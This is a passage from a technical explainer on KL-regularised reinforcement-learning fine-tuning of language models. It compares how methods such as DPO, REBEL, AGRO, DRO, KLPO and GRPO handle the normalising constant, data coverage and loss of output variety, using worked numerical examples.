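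ShiQ can reach zero loss without learning the optimal policy when the data leaves out some responses. In the four-response example, suppose the data contains AA and AB but no response that starts with B. If we train a simple table of logits with ShiQ, the loss reaches zero, but the logit for starting with B keeps its initial value. In effect, ShiQ gives B a soft Q-value of zero, as though it always led to failure. The trained policy then starts with A 94% of the time, compared with 71% for the optimal policy at $\beta=0.5$.

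Subtracting 1 from every reward shouldn't affect the optimal policy, but it makes a soft Q-value of zero as good as certain success, and the policy then starts with A only 69% of the time. The zero point of the reward therefore matters when the data is incomplete.

The same gap affects the other methods differently. SPO with the correct prompt value gives AA and AB their exact optimal probabilities. This leaves the correct 29% for responses that start with B, but the data don't determine how that 29% is split between BA and BB. With a separate value network, as in OREO and DQO, the squared errors can reach zero for any probability of A, because the value of the prompt can adjust to match. A real language model uses the same weights for all responses, so the probabilities it gives to untested text depend on how it generalises.

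The guarantees also assume that the network can represent the optimal policy and its values, and that training finds them. If no choice of parameters makes every error zero, the result is a compromise that depends on which responses the data contains and how heavily the loss weights each token. Even with a perfect network, OREO departs from the exact optimum because it adds a second KL penalty to stabilise training, which pulls the policy slightly closer to the reference model than the Gibbs policy is.

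Random tool outputs cause a further error, because the squared difference for a single transcript then also penalises differences caused by chance. Clavier and colleagues acknowledge that their loss becomes biased in this case, though the theorems still hold. With old data, the squared terms for early tokens can push later log-ratios to compensate for good or bad luck in the tool outputs.

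## How do whole-response methods avoid computing the normalising constant?

The normalising constant is the same for every response to a prompt. Whole-response methods can therefore cancel it in the training loss by comparing responses to the same prompt, or treat it as one unknown number per prompt and learn, estimate or fit it. This is a smaller task than in ShiQ and OREO, which need a soft value at every token. Policy-gradient methods such as RLOO and GRPO don't need the constant, provided they train on fresh samples.

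### One equation per response

Taking logarithms of the Gibbs policy gives an equation for each response:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}=R(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)$$

A policy that satisfies the equation for every response is optimal, so the obvious loss is the squared difference between the two sides. The log-ratio comes from the policy and the reference model, and $R$ comes from the reward model. The only missing term is $Z$, and computing it exactly would require scoring every possible response.

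$Z$ is also the average of $\exp(R/\beta)$ over the reference model's responses, but estimating it by sampling is impractical when $\beta$ is small, because a few responses with very high rewards dominate the average. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta$ were 0.1, nearly all of $Z$ would come from responses with rewards about 10 standard deviations above the mean, which are too rare to appear in any practical sample.

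The average reward is too low to replace $\beta\log Z$. In the four-response example at $\beta=0.5$, the average reward is 0.58, while $\beta\log Z$ is 0.774. With 0.58 in the equation, AB and BA would have to be 2.3 times as likely as under the reference model, and the four probabilities would add up to 1.475. No policy can satisfy that, so training would produce an approximate solution that depends on the data. Zhang shows that the shortfall is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)$, which is 0.194 here.

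### Subtracting two responses

For BA and BB, the equations at the optimum are

$$0.5\log\frac{0.283}{0.18}=1-0.774\qquad\qquad 0.5\log\frac{0.00425}{0.02}=0-0.774$$

The left-hand sides are 0.226 and −0.774. Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels the constant and leaves $1=1$. DPO uses the same cancellation with preferences in place of rewards.

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, turn the subtraction into least squares. In each round of training, their method fits

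$$\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}{\pi_t(y'|x)}-\big[R(x,y)-R(x,y')\big]\Big)^2$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of the round. The data are pairs of scored responses to the same prompt. One comes from $\pi_t$, and the other can come from $\pi_t$ or from a fixed dataset. PPO keeps four large models in memory (the policy, the reference model, the value network and the reward model), and REBEL does without the value network. Gao, Chang and colleagues report that it outperformed PPO, DPO, RLOO and REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, when they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts.

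REBEL computes its log-ratios relative to the latest policy, so each round has a new target. An exact round multiplies the policy by $\exp(R/\beta)$ and renormalises. After $T$ such rounds, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(TR/\beta)$, which is the Gibbs policy at temperature $\beta/T$. For example, ten exact rounds at $\beta=0.5$ give the optimum for $\beta=0.05$. This procedure is mirror descent, a standard optimisation method, and its convergence guarantee is for maximising reward rather than the KL-regularised objective.

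CoPG, which matched ShiQ on dialogue, subtracts in the same way but keeps the original reference model in the denominators. It can use pairs from any source. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses CoPG partly because it accepts any numerical reward. The paper's rewards were discrete ratings from a language model judge, which don't fit DPO's preference format.

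### Averaging over a group

With more than two responses, each can be compared with the average of the others. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, start from the regularised reward

$$R_\beta(x,y)=R(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

When the policy is optimal, $R_\beta$ equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ for every response to the prompt. Their method, AGRO (Any-Generation Reward Optimization), therefore minimises the variance of $R_\beta$ across the responses, which doesn't require computing $Z(x)$. Only the optimal policy provably brings this variance to zero, whichever distribution the responses come from, as long as that distribution covers everything the reference model can write. The method needs at least two scored responses per prompt, and it weights the gradient of each response's log-probability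 by that response's $R_\beta$ minus the average $R_\beta$ of the others.

With two responses, this update closely resembles CoPG's. Zhang shows that the sum of squared deviations from a group's average is proportional to the sum of squared differences over all its pairs, so averaging over the group and subtracting within pairs are the same method.

Where the KL term enters matters a great deal with old data. Tang and colleagues tested computing the usual policy gradient for the reward on old samples and adding the exact gradient of the KL penalty. In their small simulation, this combination didn't converge to the optimal policy, whereas AGRO did.

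The second token after A in the four-response example shows why. The reference model writes A or B equally often, B earns 1 and A earns nothing. At $\beta=0.5$ the optimal policy writes B 88.1% of the time. Let $p$ be the policy's probability of B, and train on samples from the reference model. With respect to B's logit relative to A's, the two updates are

$$\text{naive:}\quad 0.25-0.5\,p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\qquad\text{AGRO:}\quad 0.25\Big(1-0.5\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)$$

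The naive penalty never exceeds 0.112, because it weights each token by the policy's own probability and shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 1. The reward term stays at 0.25 because the old samples don't change, so the policy moves towards writing B every time, as it would with no penalty. AGRO's update instead reaches zero at $p=0.881$.

*Trinity-RFT* (2025), which describes a software framework for this kind of training, seems to conflict with this. It finds that the plain policy gradient, with the group's mean reward as baseline, can be a workable update direction even on off-policy data. Both findings can hold. AGRO's update and the plain one are the same at the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero. The plain gradient also points in the right direction in the example, but it keeps increasing $p$ until $p=1$.

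### Why RLOO and GRPO never need it

When the responses are sampled from the current policy, the policy gradient weights each response's $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ by $R_\beta(x,y)$ minus a baseline. The baseline can be any number that doesn't depend on the response, because its contribution averages to zero, as that of $V_\theta$ did in the comparison with soft Q-learning. Both $\beta\log Z(x)$ and zero are valid baselines, and the choice affects only the noise in the gradient estimate, so there is no need to compute $Z(x)$.

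REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO treat the response as a single action, though GRPO applies the resulting weight token by token. REINFORCE works with any such baseline or with none. RLOO uses the average reward of the other responses in the group as its baseline, which makes it the on-policy counterpart of AGRO. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, divides by the group's standard deviation and uses the result in PPO's clipped loss.

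Suppose a group contains AA, AB, AB and BA, with rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 1, at the start of training. RLOO gives AA a weight of −1 and each of the others 0.33. GRPO gives them −1.73 and 0.58. The proportions are the same, but GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation $\sigma$ and leaves the penalty alone, which has the same effect as replacing the temperature $\beta$ by $\beta\sigma$. For a prompt with a 58% success rate $\sigma$ is 0.49, and for one with a 1% success rate it is 0.10. The effective temperature therefore changes with the success rate, and GRPO allows the policy to move further from the reference model on hard prompts.

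Off-policy methods can't choose the baseline freely, because their samples don't come from the policy being trained, so they have to either cancel the normalising constant or find its value.

### Learning or estimating the constant

DRO learns it. A second network $V_\phi(x)$ takes the place of $\beta\log Z(x)$, and training adjusts the policy and $V_\phi$ together to minimise

$$\Big(R(x,y)-V_\phi(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big)^2$$

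At the joint optimum, the policy is the Gibbs policy and $V_\phi$ is the soft value of the prompt. DRO needs only one scored response per prompt, from any source, so it suits logs of user ratings with no second response to compare.

The weakness is that one response can't separate a hard prompt from a bad answer. A flexible enough $V_\phi$ can memorise $V_\phi(x)=R(x,y)$ for every training prompt. The loss is then zero and the policy hasn't moved. DRO works only to the extent that $V_\phi$ has to generalise across prompts. For rewards of 0 or 1, Zhang suggests training a network to predict the success rate $\rho(x)$ instead, on separate data, and computing the constant from it:

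$$\beta\log\big(1-\rho(x)+\rho(x)\,e^{1/\beta}\big)$$

A network trained to predict the reward itself would learn the average reward, which is too low.

SPO, the method of Cohen and colleagues, and A*-PO, another method from 2025, both estimate the constant from the reference model's samples before training. A*-PO then fits the log-ratio equation with a single new response per prompt. The constant depends only on the reference model and the reward, so one estimate is enough for the whole run. It would have to be estimated again if the reference model changed, which is why Cohen and colleagues name their fixed reference model as a limitation.

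The sample mean is unbiased, but the estimate is its logarithm, which is too low on average. In the four-response example, the true value is 0.774, and the expected estimate is 0.58 from one sample, 0.69 from two and 0.74 from four.

### Fitting the constant: KLPO

Zhang's KL-Regularized Policy Optimization (KLPO) is motivated by a mismatch between the policy that generates the training text and the policy being trained. An agent that calls tools may take minutes to finish an episode, so large systems train asynchronously, on text from older checkpoints. Even when the weights are identical, the generation and training software can assign different probabilities to the same text because they round numbers differently.

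KLPO measures the KL divergence from the sampler $\mu$, the exact policy that generated the response. For whole responses, the error in the log-ratio equation is

$$d_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}-R(x,y)+c(x),\qquad c(x)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[e^{R/\beta}\big]$$

The loss is $\frac{1}{2\beta}\mathbb{E}_\mu[d_\theta^2]$. Only the log-ratio depends on the parameters, so $\nabla d_\theta=\beta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, and the gradient of the loss is

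$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[d_\theta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]$$

Now take the objective directly. The gradient of expected reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\mu)$, with its sign reversed, is the average of $(\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\mu)-R)\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the current policy's samples. Adding $c(x)$ inside the bracket changes nothing on average and turns it into $d_\theta$. To compute the average from the sampler's responses instead, each one needs an importance weight:

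$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[d_\theta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]=\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\,d_\theta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\Big]$$

The regression gradient is therefore the regularised policy gradient without the likelihood ratio. Leaving out the ratio would normally bias a policy gradient, but here it gives the exact gradient of a different loss, which has the same minimum if the network can represent the Gibbs policy.

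This helps with old samples because the importance weight grows exponentially with the log-ratio, while $d_\theta$ grows in proportion to it. If the policy's log-probability for a long response has risen by 10 since the sampler wrote it, the importance weight is about 22,000. In the regression, the same change adds 5 to the error at $\beta=0.5$. PPO clips such weights, which biases the update, whereas KLPO has no weights to clip. KLPO's updates can still be large, because the log-ratio can become large over a long response.

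The constant remains. KLPO replaces the fixed $c(x)$ with whatever value minimises the loss for the current policy. For a squared error this is an average:

$$c_\theta(x)=\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

With this value, the loss becomes the variance of $R-\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\mu)$ over the sampler's responses, which is AGRO's loss with the sampler as the reference. In practice, the average is taken over a group of responses to the same prompt. With only one response, the variance is always zero, so the loss provides no gradient unless the constant comes from another source.

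KLPO avoids groups by working with single tokens and replacing the reward with the sampler's advantage for each token. Advantages average to zero under the sampler, so the best constant is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between two next-token distributions. Advantages normally require a value network, but Zhang proves that the final reward can replace them if the program first subtracts from each token's $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ its average over the sampler's next-token distribution. The part of the reward that was settled before the token then multiplies a quantity whose average is zero, so it adds noise but no bias. Storing the full next-token distribution at every position takes a lot of memory, so the program can instead estimate the average from a few extra tokens drawn from the sampler, without continuing the text after them.

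The result is an update that needs only one response per prompt, with no value network and no prompt constant. It is not known whether the update trains good models, because Zhang's paper, from September 2026, reports no experiments and leaves large-scale evaluation to later work. Some evidence suggests that off-policy training of this general kind can succeed. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code generation while using samples much more efficiently.

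Measuring the KL divergence from the sampler $\mu$ saves a pass through a separate reference model, but it also means the penalty no longer refers to a fixed model. As with REBEL, each exact step multiplies the latest policy by $\exp(R/\beta)$, so repeated steps don't keep the policy near the starting model, however large $\beta$ is. To restore the original penalty, a developer could subtract $\beta_0\log(\mu/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward at each step, which requires the pass through the reference model again. The Gibbs policy for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ at temperature $\beta_0$ is then the only policy that the whole-response updates leave unchanged.

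Mixing responses from several checkpoints in one batch creates another difficulty, because each checkpoint defines a different target even when the reward and $\beta$ are the same. The trained policy ends up at a compromise between these targets that depends on how old the data are.

| Method | What happens to the constant | Scored responses per prompt | KL measured from |
|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | Cancels between two responses | Two, at least one from the current policy | Previous policy |
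| CoPG | Cancels between two responses | Two, from any source | Reference model |
| AGRO | Replaced by a group average | Two or more, from any source | Reference model |
| DRO | Learned by a value network | One, from any source | Reference model |
| SPO, A*-PO | Estimated before training | One, plus many reference samples | Reference model |
| KLPO, whole responses | Fitted to the current policy | A group, or one with a separate estimate | Sampler |
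| KLPO, single tokens | Becomes a KL divergence at each token | One, from a recorded sampler | Sampler |
| RLOO, GRPO | Drops out of the gradient | Several, from the current policy | Reference model |

### Steps based on ordinary advantages

KLPO's token version has a different target policy from the whole-response version. It multiplies each token's probability by $\exp(A(s,a)/\beta)$, where $A$ is the ordinary advantage under the sampler, and renormalises at each position. When the sampler is the reference model, this gives the same policy as replacing soft values, which are computed by averaging exponentiated rewards, with average rewards. In the four-response example at $\beta=0.5$, this policy starts the response with A with probability 0.643, compared with 0.713 for the optimal policy.

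Ordinary values leave out what the improved policy can still gain at the second token, net of its KL penalty. This gain is 0.217 after A, where the reference model gets the second letter right only half the time, but 0.055 after B.

Repeating the local step doesn't close the gap. The first round moves probability away from A because of a weakness at the second token, but it also largely repairs that weakness. In later rounds, A's value is nearly equal to B's, so the updates don't move the probability back. With exact updates at $\beta=0.5$, the probability of A settles at about 0.584 under repeated local updates and 0.690 under repeated whole-response updates. Both methods end with a reward of 1, but the local one ends slightly further from the reference model, at a KL divergence of 0.569 against 0.545.

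In exchange, the local target remains achievable when tools return random results, unlike the Gibbs distribution over whole transcripts. This randomness adds noise to the returns but doesn't change KLPO's token-level gradient on average.

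## If the methods share an optimum, why do they give different results?

The methods share an optimum only if the network can represent the Gibbs policy, the data cover every response and training reaches the minimum. None of these conditions holds exactly for a language model. Policy gradients and log-ratio regression approximate the optimum differently when the network can't represent it, and offline losses don't determine the probability of responses missing from the data. Networks also seem to learn a reward more accurately than a policy from the same comparisons. Finally, the optimal policy's responses can have so little variety that a method does better by falling short of the optimum.

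### When the network can't represent the optimum

By the variational identity, policy gradients on the KL-regularised objective minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Log-ratio regression instead minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi^*(y|x)}\Big)^2\Big]$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that the data come from. Both are zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. Zhang notes that their minimisers can differ if the network can't represent $\pi^*$.

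Suppose that fine-tuning in the four-response example at $\beta=0.5$ can change only one number, $\theta$, which we add to the logit of B as the second letter. The same $\theta$ applies whatever the first letter was, and the first letter stays A 80% of the time. Matching the optimal policy requires $\theta=2$ after A, where B is the right letter, and $\theta=-2$ after B, where it is the wrong one, so a single $\theta$ has to be a compromise.

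| Policy | $\theta$ | B after A | B after B | Score on the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Policy gradient | 1.16 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Regression on the reference model's responses | 1.79 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Regression on an equal mix of the four responses | −0.43 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Unrestricted optimum | – | 0.88 | 0.015 | 0.77 |

The KL divergence weights each response by how often the policy writes it, whereas regression weights it by how often it appears in the data. BB makes up 2% of the reference model's responses, so regression on those responses gives little weight to errors on BB, and the resulting policy writes BB 8% of the time, about 19 times the optimal rate. In the equal mix, BB is a quarter of the data, and regression lowers $\theta$ to make BB rarer. This also makes B less likely after A, where B is correct, and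 the resulting policy scores below the reference model.

The compromise therefore depends on the dataset, even though every dataset here covers all four responses. Sampling from the current policy removes the difference, because the regression gradient then equals the policy gradient.

How much this matters for a large network is uncertain. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fit distributions to a target with two peaks. A single bell curve settles on one peak under $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ and spreads over both under $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$. A flexible distribution recovers both peaks under either divergence, and the researchers count language models as flexible.

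Even a flexible network may not reach the optimum, and its path during training affects the result. Resetting the reference model to the current policy $k$ times has the same optimum as a single run at $\beta/k$, for the reason given for REBEL's repeated rounds. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the two in RLHF experiments. Both methods got similar scores from the reward model, but the runs with resets achieved significantly higher true reward. The shared optimum can't explain this difference, so the paper looks for the cause in the training dynamics.

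### Responses missing from the data

Suppose that the comparisons in the four-response example involve only AA and AB. At $\beta=0.5$, the DPO loss is lowest when AB is 7.4 times as likely as AA. The optimal policy has this ratio, but so does a policy that writes BB 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% between AB and AA. In RLHF, the KL penalty would count against the second policy, because it is computed on the policy's own samples and BB's log-ratio would be 3.9. DPO never samples from the policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 proof by Song and colleagues that, for this reason, offline methods such as DPO need broader data than online RLHF.

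The KL penalty can also fail when it does apply to every response. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, analyse learning from comparisons between responses that the reference model wrote. They measure how well such data cover a policy by the coefficient

$$\mathcal{C}^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big]$$

The reference model has a coefficient of 1. In the example, the optimal policy has 1.45, a policy that always writes AB has 2.5, and one that always writes BB has 50. Ideally, the number of comparisons needed to match a good policy would depend only on that policy's coefficient. For methods that treat the learned reward as accurate, it typically depends on the largest coefficient among all policies that training could choose, because a reward error on any poorly covered response can lead training to a worse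 policy. Zhu and colleagues showed in 2023 that PPO and DPO have this weakness in a simplified linear setting.

Suppose that BB appears in a single comparison, against AA, and the labeller picks BB by mistake. Maximum likelihood would make BB's reward infinitely higher than AA's, but training stops before that, say when BB's reward is 5. The Gibbs policy for the learned reward then produces BB 98.9% of the time, and its true average reward is 0.01. The KL penalty for always producing BB is only $0.5\log 50\approx1.96$, which is too small to prevent this.

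The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of a response's rarity. If the reference model would write a response once in a million attempts, always writing it costs $13.8\beta$. Huang, Zhan and colleagues add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows in direct proportion to rarity:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\Big(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}-1\Big)^2=\mathcal{C}^\pi-1$$

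The χ² divergence equals the coverage coefficient minus 1, so it directly penalises policies that the data cover poorly. It is about a million for a policy that always gives a response with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy.

With 0.5 times this divergence as the only penalty, the optimal probability of a response is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ times $R-\lambda$, or zero if that is negative. The reward now has a linear effect instead of an exponential one. Under the mistaken reward of 5, the policy writes BB 10.6% of the time and has a true average reward of 0.77. When all the rewards are correct, however, the same penalty gives a lower average reward than the Gibbs policy gets, 0.82 against 0.91. Equal coefficients don't make the two penalties equally strong, though.

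Huang, Zhan and colleagues turn the idea into a preference loss called χPO. If we add half the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence, the optimal policy satisfies

$$R(x,y)=\beta\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)+\lambda(x)$$

The term $\lambda(x)$ cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, as $\beta\log Z$ does in DPO, so changing one line of code turns DPO into χPO. The new line adds the probability ratio to its logarithm. The χPO paper proves that, if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the number of comparisons needed depends on how well the data covers the policy χPO has to match, not on how well it covers the worst-covered policy. The paper also shows that no method can have the same guarantee for general preferences.

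A better-known fix adds a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss to keep the probability of the reference model's responses from falling. Its guarantee requires that any mixture of two policies in the policy class also belongs to the class. Language models lack this property, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that the guarantee fails without it.

Collecting new feedback corrects the mistaken reward itself. Once the policy begins to write BB, people compare BB with other responses and its reward soon falls. An online method can even favour responses whose reward is uncertain, because trying them resolves the uncertainty. Xie and colleagues did this in 2024 by subtracting the supervised term that the offline repair adds. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* criticises earlier analyses of the KL-regularised objective for relying on strong coverage assumptions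 or treating the problem as ordinary reinforcement learning. Its online algorithm uses optimism, and the algorithm's regret (the total shortfall from the optimal policy during learning) grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

### Learning a reward before a policy

Many online methods collect no new human feedback. They sample new responses and score them with a reward model trained on the old comparisons. This adds no information about what people prefer, yet the online methods usually beat offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues set out to explain why.

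They first prove that, under ideal conditions, the reward model makes no difference. Suppose the reward model can represent the log-ratios of every policy in the class and no other functions. Fitting the reward model and running DPO then search the same functions for the same optimum, so both find the same log-ratio, $\log(\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Since any policy is optimal for the reward defined by its own log-ratios, reinforcement learning on this reward with $\beta=1$ recovers $\hat\pi$, the DPO policy. The result holds for any number of comparisons and any coverage, but it requires exact optimisation and a network that can represent the best-fitting policies. The assumption of matching classes is plausible because reward models usually share most of the policy's architecture.

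Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online policies by training Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model and the offline policy started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same comparisons. To train the online policy, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model and ran DPO on the best and the worst. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts. The online policy's win rate was 10–12 points higher than the offline policy's, and the gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data.

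An online round that started from the finished offline policy improved it with no extra human data. It also improved a score that combines the likelihood of the preference data with the KL penalty, so the gain didn't depend on GPT-4o's judgments.

Using DPO for both policies removes a complication in earlier work. Xu and colleagues compared offline DPO with PPO in 2024, which changed both the data and the optimiser. Swamy and colleagues used their more controlled setting to examine five existing or plausible explanations:

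| Proposed explanation | Evidence that it isn't the whole story |
|---|---|
| Samples from the current policy are valuable in themselves | The reward model that labels them learned from the same comparisons, so they add no information about preferences |
| Offline training regularises poorly towards the reference model | Both policies used the same regulariser, and in earlier work an added KL penalty didn't fully close the gap |
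| Online training is an easier optimisation problem | Both policies used the same optimiser, and nearly tripling the training data with extra prompts barely helped |
| Reward models can use more varied data | An online round still improved the offline policy when every comparison came from one model |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar text | They did, but they were also better on familiar text, which needs its own explanation |

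Their own explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. They use the example of a maze, where a reward model only has to recognise routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall, whereas a policy needs the right direction at every junction. The same applies to text because a language model's logits act as soft Q-values, while a reward model scores only the finished response.

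Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions. If the true reward is simple, the reward model can learn it from limited data, and the hard step of deriving a policy from it is left to reinforcement learning. In effect, the online method searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies.

If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they limited summaries to two words, which require almost no planning, and the online round improved the win rate by about 1% at most. Then they replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. To compute ROUGE-L, a reward model would need to encode the human summary for each post, and a model that encoded the summary could simply generate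 it. The online round gave no improvement in this test. They also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one of the same size, as we would expect if judging were simpler.

These tests support the explanation but don't isolate it, because two-word summaries also leave less room for any method to improve. The experiment with comparisons from a single model is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Judging was still easier than writing, but an online round from the starting model only matched offline DPO. Part of the original gap may therefore be due to the source of the offline responses. A network that can't fit its target exactly would also give different results on different data, even with the same loss, as in the example with $\theta$.

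*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares log-ratio rewards with ordinary reward models and offers a competing explanation for the difference in accuracy. It argues that log-ratio rewards are less accurate because they rely on superficial cues from individual tokens, and presents evidence against the idea that they do worse because generating is harder than verifying. If that is right, a separate reward model can still learn better, but the reason is how the two compute a score.

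### When the optimum has too little variety

For any two responses, the normalising constant cancels from the Gibbs policy, which leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2|x)}{\pi^*(y_1|x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}+\frac{R(x,y_2)-R(x,y_1)}{\beta}$$

Suppose that a prompt has two good answers, which the reference model gives 80% and 20% of the time. The optimal probability of the rarer answer depends on $\beta$ and on the difference in reward:

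| $\beta$ | Equal rewards | Rarer answer scores 0.1 more | Rarer answer scores 0.1 less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 21.6% | 18.4% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 40.5% | 8.4% |
| 0.01 | 20% | 99.98% | 0.001% |

If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, a reward difference of 0.1 practically eliminates the lower-reward answer at $\beta=0.01$. At $\beta=0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the same difference makes the higher-reward answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. When the rewards are equal, as they are for correct answers in mathematics, the answers keep their relative probability under the reference model at any value of $\beta$, so a rare but correct method stays rare relative to the common one.

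GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective itself favours low variety, so better optimisation won't fix it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that the optimum gives every response a nonzero probability and infers that the policy "cannot collapse". But a response with a probability of 0.001% is unlikely to appear in a few dozen samples.

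If the exact optimum has too little variety, a method that stops short of it may look better on any test that rewards several different attempts. Training can also leave less variety than the optimum has. GX-Chen and colleagues told Qwen2.5-3B to write 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. Across several values of $\beta$ and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs produced a model that wrote only one of the numbers. In most, that number was 1, which the original model preferred. The optimum would have kept the original model's proportions, so it doesn't explain why the other number disappeared completely, especially in the runs where only 2 remained.

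Other researchers attribute the difference to the direction of the KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ makes a policy concentrate on a few of the good responses, whereas minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$ would force it to cover them all. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves a version of the claim about coverage for supervised fine-tuning, where the loss grows without limit as the policy's probability for any group of responses in the data approaches zero. Computing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$ exactly would require samples from the unknown optimum, so *Beyond Mode Collapse* matches probabilities within each group of sampled responses.

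*The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) reports that changing the divergence used to regularise training improved both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k on mathematics and database queries. This seems to conflict with GX-Chen and colleagues' finding that variety depends mainly on $\beta$, the rewards and the reference probabilities.

The two-answer example suggests how both can be right. If the penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, the rarer answer, which has the lower reward, keeps 1.8% of the probability at $\beta=0.01$, compared with 0.001% under $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. That is a large relative improvement, but the policy still gives the other answer 98% of the time. With equal rewards, the proportions remain 80 to 20 under either penalty.

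GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward so that the optimum includes all the good responses. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good response. In each batch, it picks the good response $z$ that the reference model was most likely to write, and gives every good response $y$ the reward

$$\bar R(x,y)=R(x,z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

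The added term exactly offsets a good response's lower reference probability. In the four-response example at $\beta=0.5$, it raises BA's reward from 1 to 1.40. The optimal policy then gives AB and BA a probability of 46.7% each, compared with 62.8% and 28.3% before. The average original reward rises from 0.91 to 0.93, but the KL divergence increases from 0.27 to 0.39, so MARA's policy scores lower on the original objective.

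In the test with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs wrote both about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer creative questions and checked the answers with a second reward model. The last column shows the number of meaningfully different answers.

| Method | Training reward | Second reward model | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
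| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA with the KL penalty reversed | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors in the last column are about 0.25, so only the version with the reversed penalty is noticeably more varied. By another measure, based on the answers' meaning, neither version of MARA was more varied than GRPO. In a drug-design task, MARA found 6,834 high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, but they fell into fewer structural groups (59 against 67).

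*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a different change to the reward, dividing the reward for each outcome by the policy's probability of producing it. The policy then learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. The KL penalty no longer has to prevent collapse and only keeps the policy near the reference model.

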